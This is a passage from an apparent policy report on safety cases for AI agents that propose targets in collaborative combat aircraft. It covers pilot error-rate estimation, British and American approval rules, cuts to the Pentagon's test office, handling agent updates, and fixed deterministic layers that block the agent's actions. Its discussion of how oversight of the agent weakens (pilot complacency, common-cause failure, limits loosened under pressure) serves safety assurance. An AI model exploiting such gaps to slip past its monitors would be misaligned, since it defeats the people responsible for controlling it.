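The calculation requires a failure rate for the pilot, which engineers usually estimate through human reliability analysis. They divide a job into steps, estimate how often people get each step wrong, and adjust the figures for conditions such as stress.

HEART, a British method from the 1980s, starts with an error rate for a general type of task, such as 0.02 for a routine, well-practised task that people do quickly. The analyst then increases this rate for each condition that makes mistakes more likely, judging how much of each effect applies. A shortage of time can multiply the rate by up to 11, and a faint or confusing signal by up to 10.

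For a pilot checking a target, one analyst might apply 40% of the time effect and 20% of the signal effect. The multipliers are then 1 + (0.4 × 10) = 5 and 1 + (0.2 × 9) = 2.8, and the estimated error rate is

0.02 × 5 × 2.8 = 0.28

The method also allows a second analyst to apply only 10% of the time effect, which would give 0.11. It allows a third to use the first analyst's multipliers but class the check as a complex task, with a starting rate of 0.16. The result would be 2.24, which is impossible for a probability.

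Two people checking the same target may also make the same mistake. THERP, an American method published in 1983 for nuclear power plants, allows for this by raising the second person's error rate when the first has failed. Suppose that a pilot and an airspace controller each miss one wrong target in 100. If their checks were independent, both would miss one in 10,000. If the analyst judges their dependence to be "moderate", the controller misses (1 + 6 × 0.01)/7, or about 15%, of the wrong targets that the pilot has missed, so both miss about one in 660. The dependence may be even stronger when both people read the same wrong label on a display.

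These numbers are a weak guide to a new task because they come largely from older industries and expert judgement. Nobody has yet supervised armed CCAs in a war. Even in the nuclear industry, teams of analysts using the same method sometimes produced quite different figures when the American regulator asked them to predict how control-room crews would perform in simulated emergencies.

A rough estimate of the pilot's error rate is enough for some decisions. If the agent proposes a friendly aircraft as a target once in 1,000 engagements, a pilot who misses 10% of these errors would allow one shot at a friendly aircraft in 10,000 engagements, and a pilot who misses 50% would allow one in 2,000. Both rates are far worse than a claimed rate of one in 100,000, so commanders can reject that claim without knowing which error rate is right. When the decision depends on the exact error rate, an air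 force should measure it in exercises.

### Named duty holders and dependable AI in Britain

Every British air system safety case has one owner at a time. A senior official owns it while the project develops the aircraft. Before the aircraft enters service, ownership passes to an operating duty holder, a senior officer who answers personally for the risk to life. The duty holders above and below this officer own their contributions to the case, according to the Military Aviation Authority. The operating duty holder must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

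The owner must review the case at least once a year and when a new duty holder takes over. Test flying needs its own safety case, and so does each organisation that flies the same aircraft in a different way. An argument that relies on a safety pilot and empty desert airspace, for example, would not cover a squadron at a crowded base.

The regulatory system separates the question of whether the equipment is safe to operate from whether people operate it safely. A separate airworthiness official is responsible for assessing the equipment, under the Military Aviation Authority's *Type Airworthiness Safety Assessment*, while training organisations and commanders deal mainly with the people. The regulator has had trouble getting the two considered together. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) criticised safety cases led by equipment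 teams, which often concentrated on the equipment.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare the separate approval of equipment and operators to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. An AI agent does not fit neatly into either category because it is part of the car but does some of the driver's work. Equipment specialists cannot certify its learned decisions with their usual software methods, and training schools know how to examine people but not training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would begin with interim accreditation for a particular setting and earn full accreditation through long, reliable service. Officials could withdraw accreditation at any time.

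The proposal comes from doctoral research for the Royal Navy and was still going through interviews with experts when it was published, so it has no record of preventing accidents. It would also be hard to apply to the CCA because an agent that changes every few weeks would never build up long service in one version. Officials would have to decide how much of the old version's record still counted.

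The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets broader rules on AI. Project teams must define the conditions in which the AI will work, limit what it can do, and show that it performs well enough, with more confidence where a failure would do more harm. They must also show that it behaves safely in conditions it was not built for. If an AI system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry must not adopt AI where too much uncertainty remains about the evidence.

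JSP 936 also determines how senior the approver must be. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its top civil servants, or, exceptionally, to ministers. The services and other branches can approve moderate and minor risks. Officials rate the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. If they overlook a common cause that defeats several safeguards, they will underestimate the risk and may send the decision to somebody too junior.

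The rules allow for the possibility that nobody can explain a particular decision by a machine-learning system, and they rely heavily on testing instead. The *White paper* (2026) on moving civilian research into defence points out that conditions in the field, including deliberate enemy interference, can differ from those in the tests and undermine an argument based on testing alone.

It is also unclear how far practice matches policy. The ministry described JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the tools it needs were still in development. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service, and finds that the duty to keep monitoring AI is not yet concrete in British procurement.

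### Risk grades, flight approval and testing in America

American programmes grade hazards under a Pentagon standard, MIL-STD-882E. It has four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and any accident that causes a death counts as catastrophic. Engineers combine severity with probability to rate the risk as low, medium, serious or high. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one must be accepted by the service's head of acquisition.

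Mistakes about common causes can change the risk grade. The standard's suggested range for a "remote" accident is a chance between one in a million and one in 1,000 over the life of an item. A fatal accident is a medium risk if its chance is below that range and a high risk if it is above. If the three-layer example described an aircraft's whole life, the two calculations would put the risk at opposite ends of the range.

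Engineers grade software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do, rather than by how likely it is to fail. A higher grade requires more thorough design checks and testing. Software can qualify for a lower grade if a person must complete its commands and independent safeguards cover each hazard. The lower grade is reasonable if the person checks the commands before completing them. If the pilot approves every target without looking, the engineers may have tested the software less thoroughly because they relied on a check the pilot does not make.

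The standard also ranks safeguards. Engineers should first try to remove a hazard through design, then reduce it, then add safety devices and warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Sociotechnical controls still matter, because design cannot settle whether a particular attack is wise, but a programme should not use training to cover a fault that engineers could remove.

Technical authorities separately decide whether a particular version of an aircraft is airworthy, meaning that it can take off, fly and land safely within set limits. Airworthiness approval does not cover whether a CCA will choose the right target.

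Operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can use a weapon effectively in realistic conditions. Each service has its own testers, and the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to give an independent view. For major programmes, the office approves the test plans and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress before full-scale production. Its independence matters for the CCA because Air Force testers belong to the service that wants the aircraft.

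Separate approvals give several officials a chance to object. But an airworthiness engineer may assume that the pilot will catch bad targets, while the pilot's trainers assume that the agent rarely proposes any. A single safety case for the whole system would have to include both assumptions, and its readers could notice that there is little evidence for either.

### A smaller test office

Defence Secretary Hegseth's memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) ordered the Department of Defense's independent test office to stop all work that the law did not require and to keep only 30 civilians and about 15 military staff. The office had employed 94 people, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), so the order left about half as many to carry out its legal duties.

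Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed weapons delivery. The cut would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

Some of the posts came back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, shows the change in authorised civilian posts.

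| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Several factors contributed, so the staff cuts do not explain all of the fall. The Army's future long-range assault aircraft was among the programmes that came off the list, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

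GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It also asked whether Congress needs to require oversight of programmes outside the "major" category, including those on a faster purchasing route. GAO's findings are better evidence than the former officials' predictions because the auditors examined the office after the cuts. The findings do not show that any unsafe weapon has reached a squadron. Any such harm could take years to appear, and a smaller office would be less likely to find it.

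A review from outside the programme could be an important safeguard for the CCA. The hardest claim to establish is that a busy pilot will catch the agent's mistakes, and the programme's own staff have an incentive to be optimistic about it. Testing that claim properly requires people who understand AI, aircraft and experiments with operators, but the people in the six air-warfare posts must also cover many other aircraft.

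### When the agent changes

A safety case describes one version of an aircraft, but the Air Force wants to be able to change the CCA's agent overnight. British rules call for a new review after a significant design change, a change in how the aircraft is used, or an accident. JSP 936 requires teams to test both new and existing behaviour after an update, because a model that learns something new may lose an ability it had. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that fast-changing AI needs continuous checking, because accuracy measured in a single set of tests soon goes out of date.

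Repeating every test each night would be impractical, so a good safety case shows which tests an update affects. If engineers change how the agent identifies aircraft, they can still rely on earlier tests of an unchanged weapon lock, but not on earlier tests of the agent's accuracy. The exercises with pilots may also be out of date, because the new agent will make different mistakes.

Improving an agent can weaken the pilot's check on it. Suppose an agent proposes a friendly aircraft as the target in 50 of 10,000 engagements, and the pilot misses a quarter of these errors, which leads to 12.5 wrong shots on average. An update cuts the errors to ten. If the pilot still missed a quarter, there would be 2.5 wrong shots. But people tend to check a reliable machine less carefully, and a pilot who now missed half would allow five. The update would still make the aircraft safer, but there would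 be twice as many wrong shots as exercises from before the update would suggest.

An air force could sort changes in advance by the checks they need. Automated tests might be enough for a small correction to the layout of a report, but a new way of choosing targets would need new flights, exercises with pilots and the duty holder's approval. A template by Bloomfield and colleagues divides the argument for a change into claims that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have made and installed it correctly, and that the arrangements for making changes are sound. For a CCA squadron, the last claim, which is easy to neglect, would include showing that the squadron can reload the old version quickly and knows which version each jet is carrying.

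Sorting changes this way tempts people to label a large change as small, especially when a squadron is losing jets and wants the new software that night. Whoever promised the update should therefore not choose the label. The duty holder could also limit how many small changes may follow one another before a full review, since many small changes can add up to a different agent.

### Fixed limits around the agent

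Reapproval would be easier if some of the software stayed the same. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) argues for a fixed layer between the agent and the aircraft's actions. The layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result. It checks each proposed action against the rules of engagement, the human approvals and the mission's boundaries, and blocks any action that breaks them. The company compares this arrangement to that of a human drone operator, who may fly the aircraft but must ask a superior before exceeding set limits.

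BAE Systems sells autonomous systems to armed forces and has an interest in persuading them that its design is trustworthy. The article's main example, a team of drones that finds a target and waits for a person to decide, is an illustration, and the article gives no test results.

The British regulator, which has no product to sell, supports much of the same approach. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning rely on models that stay fixed after training, with monitors built by traditional methods. Safety software that keeps adapting in use would be much harder to certify. The regulator also says that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible, so designers should assume that the AI may behave strangely and should limit the harm it could do.

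A fixed layer, like a run-time assurance monitor, is easier to check than the agent. Its evidence in a safety case also remains useful with a new agent, as long as the layer and its connections have not changed. But the layer can only check actions against the information it receives. If the identification feed labels a friendly jet as hostile and the pilot approves the shot, the shot may appear to satisfy every rule. A layer that blocks actions also cannot make the agent protect a tanker it has left undefended.

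The same layer would probably run in every CCA, so a mistake in it would be a common cause of failure across the fleet. People also set its limits and may loosen them under pressure. An air force could require approval from outside the squadron for any change that gives the agent more freedom, while letting the squadron tighten the limits immediately.

Planners could also use the layer to support the pilot's check by enforcing the rule from the F-35 example. The layer would refuse any target inside the circle that a friendly jet might have reached since its last position report. The CCA could apply this rule without judgement, even after losing its link. The rule would have the same drawback during long jamming, and it would not protect a friendly aircraft that had never reported its position.
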